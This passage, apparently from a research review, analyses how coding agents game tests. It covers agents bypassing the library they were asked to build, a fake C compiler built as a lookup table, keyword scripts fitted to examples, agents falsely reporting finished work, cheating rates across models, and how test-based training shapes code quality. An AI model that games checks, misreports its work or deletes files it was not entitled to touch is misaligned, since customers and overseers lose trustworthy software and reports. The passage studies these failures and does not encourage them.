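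The researchers ablated all 12 subsystems that the audit had classed as dead, and the number of passing tests never changed. Ablating two grid-navigation subsystems that were in use made 15 and 7 of their 34 tests fail. The verdict "dead" is therefore well supported. The verdict "in use" has weaker support, because the ablation covered only three of the 24 in-use cases in which the agent had built its own demo, and the audit counted a subsystem as in use if the demo called the library even once. For one GPT run, the paper lists grid navigation as in use but elsewhere describes the library as having no grid-navigation service. The true number of bypasses may therefore be somewhat higher than the audit found.

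### Near-perfect scores and unused libraries

The table lists the three runs for each combination in order.

| Instructions | Agent | Scores out of 222 | Subsystems dead or missing, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Claude | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| No access | GPT | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access with a warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Access with a warning | GPT | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
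| Access without the warning | Claude | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Access without the warning | GPT | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222, but in seven of those 11 at least one subsystem was dead or missing. A Claude run with all four subsystems in use and a GPT run with three dead ones both scored 222, so the score does not show whether the subsystems are in use. One GPT run scored 221 without building a library, producing only a demo application in a single file of 1,758 lines.

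In four of the seven runs, the affected subsystems were all dead, meaning that the library contained code for them but the ablation showed that the demo did not depend on it. That code may still work, but the researchers scored each of these runs on the agent's own demo, so nobody knows how it would do in another application. In the other three runs, which all had the looser instructions, at least one subsystem was missing altogether.

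The comparison with the runs without access is weaker than it looks in the table. Ma and colleagues report that none of those six runs came with a demo (though Claude's closing message in one of them mentions a small one), so the researchers wrote six demos themselves and connected them to the libraries. This meant that no subsystem could be dead. Only missing subsystems can be compared fairly, and they turned up in none of the six runs without access and three of the 12 with it. If access made no difference, all three would still fall among the 12 about 27% of the time. The count of zero is also debatable, because one of Claude's libraries had no code for moving between cells with the arrow keys. The paper lists that library's grid navigation as in use, but it looks missing by the audit's own definition.

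The scores without access also depend a little on the researchers' demos. One demo initially supplied navigation behaviour that the GPT library lacked, and removing that behaviour from the demo lowered the score from 170 to 148. Ma and colleagues estimate the remaining error at no more than eight behaviours per run, which is small compared with the gap between these scores and 222.

The experiment shows that an agent can get a near-perfect score on sound tests while the thing it was asked for is unused or does not exist. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because it covers only one task and two agents, with three runs for each combination. Ma and colleagues leave that question open.

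The bypasses were also uneven across the table's features. Selection was dead or missing in seven runs, sorting and resizing in six each, and grid navigation in only one. The researchers suggest that the form of the code may matter. The task description asked for grid navigation as a directive and for sorting and selection as services. In Angular, a directive is behaviour that a developer attaches to a page element, which takes little more than adding its name to the page's template. A page that uses a service has to import it and call its methods, so writing a few lines of selection code instead may have been easier. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

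### The tests or the demo?

Agents that could run the tests also received the React demonstration pages, and they had to build their own demo to run the suite. Ma and colleagues argue that the demo does not confound the result, because a library is only useful inside some application and a competent developer knows that its demo should run on the library. That is a good reason to hold the agent responsible, but it does not show what caused the result. The experiment has no condition in which agents reproduce a set of demo pages without tests. Those agents might also write the behaviour straight into the pages, because that is the quickest way to get each one working.

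In the run that scored 161, GPT had access to the tests, with the warning, but only displayed the tool's help text and never ran the suite. It built a library, reviewed it and exited after about nine minutes. The researchers supplied a demo, and the score was within the range of the runs without access, with all four subsystems in the library. Ma and colleagues conclude that the bypass comes from using the tests, not from having them. But this agent also built no demo, so it had nowhere outside the library to put the behaviour. One short run is not enough to tell whether the bypass was absent because the agent never ran the tests or because it built no demo.

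### How the two agents differed

GPT bypassed or omitted most of the audited subsystems in all five runs where it used the tests, with or without the warning. Claude kept the whole library in use in four of its six runs with access to the tests, including all three with the warning.

The warning may have worked for Claude, whose two bypasses in six runs both came in the three runs without it, but chance alone would produce that split one time in five. The difference between the agents can't be attributed to the language models, because Copilot's default instructions and tools also differ between them. The comparison is small but still fair for a user choosing between the two products, who may not care about the reason for the difference.

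### What happened to the craft

Ma and colleagues counted three signs of peripheral craft in Claude's nine runs.

| Sign of craft | No access (3 runs) | Access (6 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Package manifest | 3 | 0 |
| Tests written by the agent | 3 (10 or 11 files each) | 0 |
| Strict typing | 3 | 1 |

The four runs in which Claude's library survived had no manifest and no tests of their own either, so an audit of the core deliverable alone would have passed them.

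Lack of time is a poor explanation for neglecting something as small as a manifest. Claude worked for 17 to 27 minutes without access to the tests and for 65 to 221 minutes with it, and in the longer runs it called the test suite 35 to 114 times.

The choice of tools explains part of the loss. In all three runs without access, Claude set up the project with Angular's own command-line tool. With access, it did so only once and otherwise used Vite, a general-purpose build tool, alone. According to Angular's *Workspace and project file structure*, the command that generates a new library also creates the manifest. Angular's tool also turns on strict typing by default. An agent that starts with Vite alone has to add the manifest itself. GPT's runs are consistent with this explanation, since all nine had strict typing, which its chosen tool turns on automatically.

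The missing manifests and the looser typing may both come from one early decision. In one run with access to the tests, Claude proposed in its notes a single application for both the library code and the stories, "Rather than setting up a complex workspace structure". The need to serve demo pages for the tests could well have encouraged this layout. This looks more like one shortcut than several separate acts of neglect, though the agent still made the decision and the customer still has no manifest.

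The loss of self-written tests is the firmest of the three findings because it holds for both agents. All six runs without access to the suite included one to 11 test files written by the agent, and none of the 12 runs with access included any. If access had no effect, a split this complete would occur once in 18,564 times. Angular's tool creates template test files by default, which may have prompted some of Claude's, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. Even the GPT run that had access but never used the suite included no tests of its own, although that run was so short that haste could be the reason.

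It is less clear whether this is harmful. The 222 browser tests checked far more of the table's behaviour than the agents' own tests did, and a developer who already had a good suite might reasonably see no need for a second one. But the supplied suite tests the demo, so where the demo does not use the library, someone could break the library's selection code and all 222 tests would still pass.

The evidence on manifests and typing comes only from Claude. Ma and colleagues say they report these two signs for Claude because its results varied with access. Two of GPT's three runs without access had a manifest, but the paper gives no count for its runs with access, so the table should not be taken as typical of both agents.

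### Integrity or competence?

Ma and colleagues find some support for each of two explanations of the bypass. The agent may lack integrity, recognising that the tests are only a stand-in for the job but gaming them anyway, or it may lack competence and fail to see that the demo is supposed to run on the library.

As evidence about integrity, they cite the agents' summaries of their own reasoning. In its ninth message, GPT planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and that run ended with three subsystems missing. But Claude, in a run with the warning, looked up what the tests expected "to understand the minimum implementation needed", and its finished library used all four subsystems. Such statements therefore do not reliably predict a bypass. The summaries are also incomplete, since the companies encrypt the models' full reasoning.

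Ma and colleagues cite the closing messages as evidence that the problem is one of competence. The GPT run that produced a single application file ended by listing "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among the finished work. They take this as a sign that the agent does not see that its report doesn't match what it built. They may be right, but a dishonest agent would send the same message. False reports of finished work are also common where there are no tests to game. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs the agent did not open every file, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user.

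The delivered code seems more informative than the messages. In one GPT run with the warning, the demo correctly attaches the library's navigation directives but has its own versions of selection, sorting and resizing. So the agent could connect a demo to a library, which counts against a simple lack of skill. The library also contains services for selection, sorting and resizing that no test exercised, and an agent interested only in the score had no reason to write them. A plausible account is that GPT wrote the services because the task asked for them, then got each story working by the shortest route and never went back to make the demo use the services. That would be carelessness about the request rather than deliberate gaming or inability.

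Agents may also neglect requirements because they forget them. According to Anthropic's guide, its agent may start to lose track of earlier instructions as its context window, the text the model can take in at once, fills up. Claude's runs with access to the tests lasted between 212 and 968 turns, against 92 to 177 without, so it may have lost track of the demand for a reusable library during hours of fixing failed tests. Forgetting cannot fully explain the neglect, since almost at the start GPT planned to build only what the tests could observe.

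Asking the agent at the end of each run whether its demo used the library's selection service would help to distinguish these readings. If the agent correctly answered no, it would be hard to argue that it had not noticed.

### Validation self-awareness

Ma and colleagues attribute both the incomplete libraries and the bypassed ones to a lack of "validation self-awareness", their term for the disposition to choose a check that suits the product and carry it out unprompted. A competent engineer checks a product the way its users will use it, for example by opening a web component in a browser. Ma and colleagues found this disposition in none of the 18 runs.

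Without access to the test suite, the agents relied on unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately and here did not cover the clicking and dragging that the browser tests did. Only one of the six runs shows any sign that the agent considered a browser test. In that run, Claude judged that "the unit tests cover the logic" and went ahead without one. The library it built failed 33 of the 222 tests, which was still the best result of the six. With access, according to Ma and colleagues, the agents left all checking to the supplied suite and made passing it their goal.

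They conclude that the agents lack the disposition to validate their work, not the capability, since an agent that runs a test suite 114 times is plainly capable of it. This inference seems hasty, because running a suite that someone else has designed takes much less skill than designing one. *TestSuiteBench* (Vechev, 2026) had agents write test suites for 165 applications from detailed specifications, then counted how many planted faults the suites caught. Even the best agents' suites caught fewer than 60%. Programs that agents wrote from the same specifications passed 82% of the reference tests, so the agents were better at building the software than at checking it.

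Other results suggest that agents often check their work unprompted but learn too little from it. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last, and found that they declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. When asked directly whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, little better than chance. In *FeatureArc* (2026), which also has agents extend software in stages, only 52.7% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. When the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%. Even an agent with a perfect disposition would deliver a lot of faulty work if its tests were this poor.

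The disposition probably varies between models. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded how often agents ran their own program's demonstration script at least once before finishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%, and Gemini Flash in none. Running the script once is a low standard and does not show that the agent chose a suitable check, but it is the kind of step Ma and colleagues have in mind.

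Claude's three runs with the warning are also a difficult case for their claim. In each, the agent ran browser tests on a demo that used the library in all four subsystems, which is close to what a careful developer would do. Ma and colleagues do not count these runs because the researchers had supplied the tests. Their standard requires an agent to set up a browser test when nobody has offered one, and no agent did so in the six runs without access.

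## How far do visible test scores overstate what the software can do?

The table experiment used a single suite of 222 checks, so once an agent could run it, no held-out tests were left to show how the finished table behaved outside those checks. Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI designed SpecBench in May 2026 to measure how software behaves outside the tests an agent can see. Each task has both visible and held-out tests, and the main result is the test gap.

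### Two suites for one specification

SpecBench has 30 tasks. In each, the agent builds a program from a written specification, some starter code and the visible tests. The smallest program is a parser for JSON, a common text format for data, and the researchers' reference version has about 1,500 lines of code. The largest is an operating-system kernel, which controls a computer's hardware, and its reference version has about 110,000 lines. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The reference programs pass all the visible and held-out tests, so a full score is always possible.

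The tasks follow the pattern of the database task mentioned earlier, with single features in the visible tests and combinations in the held-out ones. A query in SQL, the language that databases use, shows how a program can pass one suite and fail the other. Suppose a company has a table of employees, with each person's salary and department number (dept), and a table of departments, with each department's number and name. It wants the names of the departments where the average salary is above 50,000:

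`SELECT name, AVG(salary) FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept = number GROUP BY name HAVING AVG(salary) > 50000`

In the full query, JOIN adds a department name to each employee, GROUP BY groups employees by department, HAVING removes the departments that pay too little, and SELECT chooses what to display. A visible test of GROUP BY alone might group employees by department number, which is already in their table. The full query groups them by department name, which is available only after the JOIN. GROUP BY code that reads only the original table passes the visible test but fails on the full query.

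One agent built a database with this fault. It wrote a separate handler for each feature, and the handlers shared no record of which columns a query had brought together. The database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. The task has only 11 held-out tests, so each one moves the gap by about nine points. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern feature isolation, and it was the most common failure they found.

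Some held-out tests check a kind of behaviour that the visible tests leave out. In the task of building a C compiler, 61 of the 299 held-out tests check that the compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The visible tests cover arithmetic, pointers, control flow and other features of valid programs. Rejecting invalid code is part of a C compiler's job, so the requirement is fair. But a compiler that fails these tests is missing a whole kind of behaviour, which is different from failing to combine features that work separately.

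### Program size

Zhao and colleagues collected about two thousand runs from three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several models from Chinese companies. In most settings, scores on the visible tests were close to 100%, while scores on the held-out tests varied widely.

The gap grew with the size of the program. Where the reference version had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no held-out test. The 90th percentile, the gap that nine runs in ten stayed below, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size.

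That slope describes the worst gaps, not the typical one, although the average gap grew too. The fit is also loose, with an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some small programs have features that interact awkwardly, and some large ones split easily into independent parts.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact, which grows much faster than the number of tests. Wang and Huang's argument about agents with many tools relies on the same mechanism. The benchmark's figures fit this explanation. The small tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines of reference code, or about ten per thousand lines, while the large ones average 54 tests for 45,600 lines, or just over one per thousand. It is hard to tell from these figures whether large programs have large gaps because of their size or because they have so few visible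 tests per line.

Time may also matter. Each step an agent took was limited to 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers. A full tree search, one way of organising the steps, typically finished in two to four hours. Kernels got no comparable allowance, though they need far more code. An agent that has to write a kernel under the same time limit as a JSON parser has little time for anything the visible tests do not require. In the economists' model, scarce effort leads to the same kind of neglect, though a shortage of time would also hurt an agent that never looked at a test.

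### Stronger and weaker models

Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and held-out scores. Zhao and colleagues used scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as a rough measure of strength. All the models had nearly the same visible scores, so the larger gaps came from lower held-out scores.

The larger gaps for weaker models are limited evidence of gaming. If every model passes nearly all the visible tests, the gap is roughly 100 minus the held-out score, so a larger gap means little more than worse software, which is expected from a weaker model. The finding is still useful because it shows that the visible tests missed this difference in quality. A company choosing between two agents by their visible scores could have picked the cheaper one and found out later that its programs broke when customers combined two features.

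Strong models still had substantial gaps. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its work.

### Searching for a higher score

The agents in SpecBench did not simply work until they were satisfied. An outer program ran each agent again and again, and every step produced a new version of the whole codebase. The researchers compared three such programs:

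- **Linear** improves the latest version each time and delivers the last one.
- **Autoresearch** also follows a single line of versions but keeps the one with the best visible score so far.
- **AIDE** builds a tree. It picks the most promising version by visible score and asks the agent to fix it, improve it or draft something new.

No method was best for every agent. Codex had its highest held-out score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. The choice of method made almost no difference for Claude Code. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method matters less than the model.

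The search can still make a bad outcome much worse, as it did in one of Codex's runs on the C compiler. A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions that the machine can execute. Codex instead ran the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already on the computer, and saved their output in a 2,900-line table. The table is indexed by a hash, a short code computed from each program's text. The finished "compiler" computes the hash of whatever program it receives, looks up the saved output, and produces instructions that print it. It passed 97% of the visible tests this way, but it failed all the held-out ones because it has no code to analyse or translate C.

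Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. AIDE compares versions by visible score, so it selected the lookup table, a full-scale version of the one in the sorting example. Codex wrote the fake, but the customer received it only because an automatic rule ranked it above the real compiler. If a search keeps whatever scores highest, the share of runs that deliver a cheat can therefore be much higher than the share of attempts in which the agent cheats.

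A longer search did not remove the gap. Zhao and colleagues tracked the average gap among the middle half of runs, which excludes the extremes, and it stayed above zero throughout for every agent. For Codex and Claude Code, it rose in the later steps. The 90th percentile of the gap often rose as well.

The gap can grow even as the software improves, however. The genuine compiler had a gap of 10 points. If more work had raised its scores to 95% on the visible tests and 70% on the held-out ones, the gap would have grown to 25 points, but the compiler would have been far better. A compiler that cannot compile anything has a gap of zero. With AIDE, gaps on this task ranged from zero, for such compilers, to 99 points, with a median of 55. The gap is therefore informative only alongside the scores. The held-out score at each step would better measure the effect of longer searches, but the published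 curves show only the gap.

### Gains that disappear in use

In an earlier study, described in an appendix to the SpecBench paper, Zhao and colleagues looked at agents that improve existing code instead of writing it from scratch. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and each run had 100 steps.

One part of the study had 43 tasks about GPU kernels, which are small routines that run on graphics processors and do the heavy arithmetic in AI training. The agent could measure how fast its routine ran by itself. The researchers then ran a private test, in which they put the routine into a complete training job and measured the speed of the whole job. In 73.8% of cases, the routine was faster by itself but the training job was no faster, or the private test failed altogether.

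The other part had ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. The agent saw its score on a limited set of instances, and the researchers scored the result on the full hidden set. In 46.8% of cases, the visible score rose without a real improvement. The figures for both parts are averages that include runs with periodic self-review; in the runs without it, they were 78.5% and 44.1%.

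Zhao and colleagues count all of these cases as reward hacking, which seems too harsh for the kernels. If a routine takes 2% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1% of the total. A saving that small can disappear in the variation between measurements, even though the agent did nothing wrong. The label may fit other cases they mention, such as edits that switch off the calculation of gradients, which training depends on, and edits that work only for data of the sizes in the test. The published rate counts these shortcuts together with honest improvements to routines that take little of the training time.

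The optimisation problems are a cleaner test because the visible and hidden scores measure the same thing on different instances. But there are only ten problems, so the rates are uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 43%, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

The mismatch grew with more steps. The share of kernel tasks with a visible gain was 26.4 points above the share with a real gain after 10 steps, and 57.8 points above it after 100. This is probably because the agents found most of the real improvements early, while the visible measure could keep rising.

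### Two examples and six hidden cases

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) found a much larger drop on a different task, in which coding agents had to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers or one that answers questions about a company's database. The coding agents used the Codex harness with five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and Qwen3.6.

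In ten of the 25 tasks, the builder started with an empty folder, a detailed written requirement and two example cases. It could submit its work up to ten times over eight hours, and each time it received a score and comments on the examples. The researchers then froze the finished agent and ran it on six held-out cases. A language model graded the results from 0 to 100, using criteria drawn from the requirement.

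The 50 runs averaged 11.2 on the held-out cases, and 20 scored zero. Eleven runs had ended development scoring at least 90 on the examples, but they averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases.

One of the eleven was a plain case of fitting the examples. Qwen3.6 had to build an agent that analyses databases on request. It wrote a 2,073-line script that never calls a language model. The script searches the request for phrases from the two examples, classifies it as the "commerce" or "adoption" case, and runs queries prepared for that case. Its final score on the examples was 96, despite comments on its last submission that the results page had names from an example written into it. On five of the six held-out cases, the script stopped after a hundredth of a second because it did not recognise the request. On the sixth, it looked for a table that did not exist.

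The average of 9.9 does not mean that the agents did a tenth of the job. Across the traced runs in these tasks, 58% of the held-out executions scored zero because the agent crashed, ran out of time or failed some other basic check. An agent that mostly works but crashes on an unfamiliar file scores zero on that case, whereas in a suite of many small tests it might lose a few points for the same fault. The held-out cases are also designed to cover parts of the requirement that the two examples leave out.

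Wang and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, build all ten agents again under a revised requirement, and gave the finished agents 25 minutes per case instead of ten. None of them used all of that time, so running time was not the main obstacle. They averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the held-out cases, and the held-out score was lower on every task.

Five other tasks allow a fairer comparison because their visible and held-out cases came from the same pool, so neither set should have been harder. In these tasks, the builder received a working agent and had to raise its score on an existing benchmark. The improved agents gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the held-out ones.

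Part of this difference is luck. The researchers kept whichever of up to five versions scored highest on the visible cases, which numbered as few as ten. Suppose that no version is better than the original and that each of the ten cases is a coin toss. A single version will solve 5 on average, but the best of five will solve about 6.8. That would look like a gain of 18 percentage points, but it would disappear on new cases. Real cases are more predictable than coin tosses, so the effect is smaller, but Wang and colleagues agree that selection contributed. In 19 of the 25 runs, the chosen version was at most one case ahead of the runner-up.

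The code is stronger evidence of narrowing than the scores. In 14 of those 25 runs, the builders had fitted their agents to the visible cases. On a benchmark of office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had its agent look for keywords in each request and follow instructions written for the matching type of visible task. The agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases, probably far more than luck could explain, and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones. It did worse than the original agent on 20 held-out tasks and better on six.

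### How much of the gap is neglect?

Visible and held-out scores can also differ when the programmer has never seen a test. Suppose a database handles each feature correctly nine times out of ten, and the faults are independent of one another. If each visible test uses one feature, the database will pass 90% of them. If each held-out test combines four features, it will pass only when all four work, or about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The 24-point gap comes entirely from the held-out tests being harder.

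SpecBench cannot separate this from narrowing because its agents always had the visible tests. The table experiment included the missing comparison, since some of its agents worked without access to the suite. If SpecBench agents did better on the held-out tests without the visible ones, that would mean access had drawn effort away from the rest of the specification. If they did worse, the visible tests had helped overall, however large the gap between visible and held-out scores.

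Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind, and the results favour the second possibility. They varied the number of example cases on two tasks, ran each condition three times, and scored the finished agents on the same held-out cases.

| Example cases | PDF translator, held-out score | Slide maker, held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

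Without examples, the agents were almost useless. Two examples made them much better on cases that the builder never saw, so the examples that the builders overfitted to also got the software working. The drop for the slide maker with four examples might be a sign of narrowing, but three runs are too few to tell. The experiment used one model, and builders without examples got no feedback at all, so the results may not carry over to tasks with clearer specifications.

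Inability clearly explains part of the gap too. In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to existing products, the comments on its visible cases named a requirement that it had violated, and the delivered software violated the same requirement on the held-out cases. The model had been told about the violation but failed to fix it. Weaker models also had larger gaps in SpecBench, which also suggests inability.

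The strongest evidence of narrowing in SpecBench comes from the database task, whose gap shrank sharply when the researchers added the missing tests. The lookup-table compiler and Qwen3.6's script are also clear cases. But nobody has worked out how much of the average gap is due to neglect and how much to difficulty, and the size of a gap alone is not enough to tell.

A customer who orders a database and sees a 100% pass rate will overestimate it by the same amount whether the agent neglected combined queries or tried to support them and failed. The cause matters for the remedy, because an extra test can direct the agent's effort to combined queries but can't give it the skill to implement them.

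### Outright cheating

Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits, such as the lookup table, when they sorted the programs by type of failure. Far more programs had isolated features or failed in unusual cases. A large gap is therefore poor evidence that an agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reached a similar conclusion by comparing ways to detect cheating. It gave agents programming problems in which they could easily store the test answers or edit the test files. A language model that judged the agents' work was very effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added little.

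How often agents cheat depends heavily on the situation. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the evaluation organisation METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, often by trying to steal the grading criteria. Claude Code used the same model in SpecBench. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents working in teams that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

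Rates like these are easier to compare when every model faces the same opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in ordinary command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. The most recent comparison is in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. It reports how often agents using each of 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results from the tracker.

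| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, and they show that not all current agents cheat often. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

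The tracker measures conduct, and its definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary to reach a goal as well as tampering with the scorer. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, which would not show up as a test gap. Conversely, the database with isolated handlers would probably count as honest work in Gray Swan's scenarios, since the agent that built it tampered with nothing and broke no rule.

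So we can't tell from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% how large its test gap would be. SpecBench's results come from much older models, such as GPT-5.2-Codex from December 2025. Stronger models had smaller gaps on its 30 tasks, so current models would probably do better on them. But people also give stronger agents larger programs to build, and the gaps were worst on the largest programs.

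## Does training on test results make a model neglect other qualities?

The agents discussed so far encountered tests while working on a job. Developers also use tests earlier, when they train the language model inside the agent. If that training teaches a model to neglect qualities its tests don't check, the model will neglect them even on jobs where it has no tests to run. In Wang and Huang's terms, training on tests might raise λ, the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour.

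### How a passed test changes the model

The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a training program scores the model's output and adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely. In a common version, described in *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several answers to each task, the training program grades them, and an algorithm called GRPO updates the model. When tests are used for grading, the model's code typically gets a reward of 1 if it passes them all and 0 otherwise.

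GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same task. An answer with reward r has the advantage

(r − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the model writes eight programs for a task and two pass. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing program has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The model writes a program piece by piece, giving each piece a probability. The update raises the probability of the pieces in the passing programs and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones. If all eight programs pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

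The two passing programs both have an advantage of 1.7, even if one is much easier to read than the other. Training also reinforces the whole program, so bad variable names in a passing program become more likely along with the logic that made it pass.

### What happens to a quality outside the reward

An untested quality gets no direct push, but it can still change if it tends to go along with passing or failing. Let q be the share of a model's programs that have some quality, p₁ the pass rate of those programs, and p₀ the pass rate of the others. In a simplified version of training, the model comes to write programs in the proportions found among its passing ones. After one round the share is

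q′ = q p₁ / (q p₁ + (1 − q) p₀).

Suppose half the programs a model writes check user input before acting on it, and each round of training teaches the model to reproduce the mix of programs that passed. The extra code brings extra mistakes, so programs with the checks pass 40% of the time, against 50% for the rest. Their share drops from 50% to 44% after one round and to about 10% after ten, although no test penalises the checks. If the two pass rates were swapped, the share would rise to about 90% after ten rounds. Real updates change the share more slowly, and pass rates change during training, but the share moves in the same direction.

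If the pass rates are equal, the share stays the same on average, though it can drift by chance depending on which programs happen to pass. The training algorithm can also cause drift. The original GRPO averages the update over the length of an answer, which penalises long wrong answers too little, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Models therefore tend to produce longer answers, especially wrong ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, found no study that directly measured whether the code itself becomes more verbose as a result.

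*The Verification Horizon* reports that about 30% of a Qwen model's attempts at software repairs showed visible-test overfitting. Of those attempts, 52% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts. The lower pass rate suggests that training would discourage this overfitting, though the overall rates could be misleading. The model may have overfitted mainly on hard tasks, and GRPO compares only attempts at the same task.

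*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of unscored work getting worse. An agent has to write its requests to the harness in a fixed format, and harnesses often repair small errors without reporting them. In a stress test on 160 tasks, the researchers gave no reward to runs with visibly invalid requests, but the software that read the requests still corrected some errors before the check. The success rate rose to about 75% and then collapsed, and format problems appeared. The collapse did not happen when the researchers also checked the model's raw text. Format errors that had no effect on the score at first had probably built up until they damaged the scored work too.

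### The same tasks with weak and strong tests

*Arctic-SWE* also reports a paired experiment on test strength. The tasks were repairs to real software projects, each with a written description of the fault. A language model looked for weak tests by writing plausible but wrong repairs and running the tests on them. On 5,351 of 17,861 tasks, a wrong repair earned the full reward. One task asked for a fix to a function that should flip every pixel of a black-and-white image. The test called the function but ignored the result, so code that returned the image unchanged passed.

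The same language model then strengthened the tests, adding an average of four or five per task. Each new test had to follow from the description of the fault or from the project's established public behaviour. The developers' own repair had to pass, and the unrepaired code had to fail. This produced 4,889 tasks, each with an original and a strengthened version of the tests. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, once with each version.

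The researchers measured both runs on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of faults in public software, and used a separate set of tests to check whether each repair worked. The score is the percentage of problems the model repairs in a single attempt, averaged over four attempts. The model scored 47.4% before training. It reached 59.1% after 200 training steps with the stronger tests, but at most 55.5% through step 350 with the original tests. The stronger-test run was ahead at every step where the researchers compared the two.

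The model trained with the original tests did worse on new problems but better on the training tasks, where each run was graded by its own tests. By step 250, all eight of its attempts passed on 41% of the training tasks, compared with 29% for the model trained with the stronger tests.

Training on even the weak tests raised the model's score by up to 8 points. The stronger tests added at least another 3.6 points, or about 17 of the 483 problems. This difference is modest and appears to come from single training runs. The researchers acknowledge that most of their comparisons used only one run per condition, but *The Verification Horizon* supports the general finding. When the Qwen Team removed training tasks with unclear instructions or tests that did not match them, results improved on two benchmarks and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified.

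The reason the weak tests led to a lower score is less clear. They rewarded wrong repairs, which may have taught the model to stop at partial fixes. But the training program also retired a task once all eight attempts passed, so weak tests would have removed some tasks before the model could solve them correctly. The lower score could come partly from this lost practice. Liu, Wang and colleagues say the comparison does not identify which shortcuts the model learned.

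The benchmark score also measures only the main task, fixing the fault, so a model could gain 12 points while its code became harder to read or less secure.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to exploit tests outright. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found this with training on tasks designed to be exploitable, but training on ordinary coding tasks lowered the rate of exploitation on one benchmark and left it fairly low on another.

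### Correct queries that an attacker can abuse

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on qualities outside the tests. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, they trained small Qwen2.5-Coder models on test results alone, then examined the models' code with analysis tools that were not used in the reward.

One of their benchmarks, SafeSQL, has 85 test tasks that involve database queries. If a program builds a query by pasting in the user's text, an attacker can type SQL and have the database run it. A safe program passes the user's text to the database separately, as data. Both programs return the same results for ordinary input, so ordinary tests do not show which one is safe.

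The table shows the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, before and after training on tests alone.

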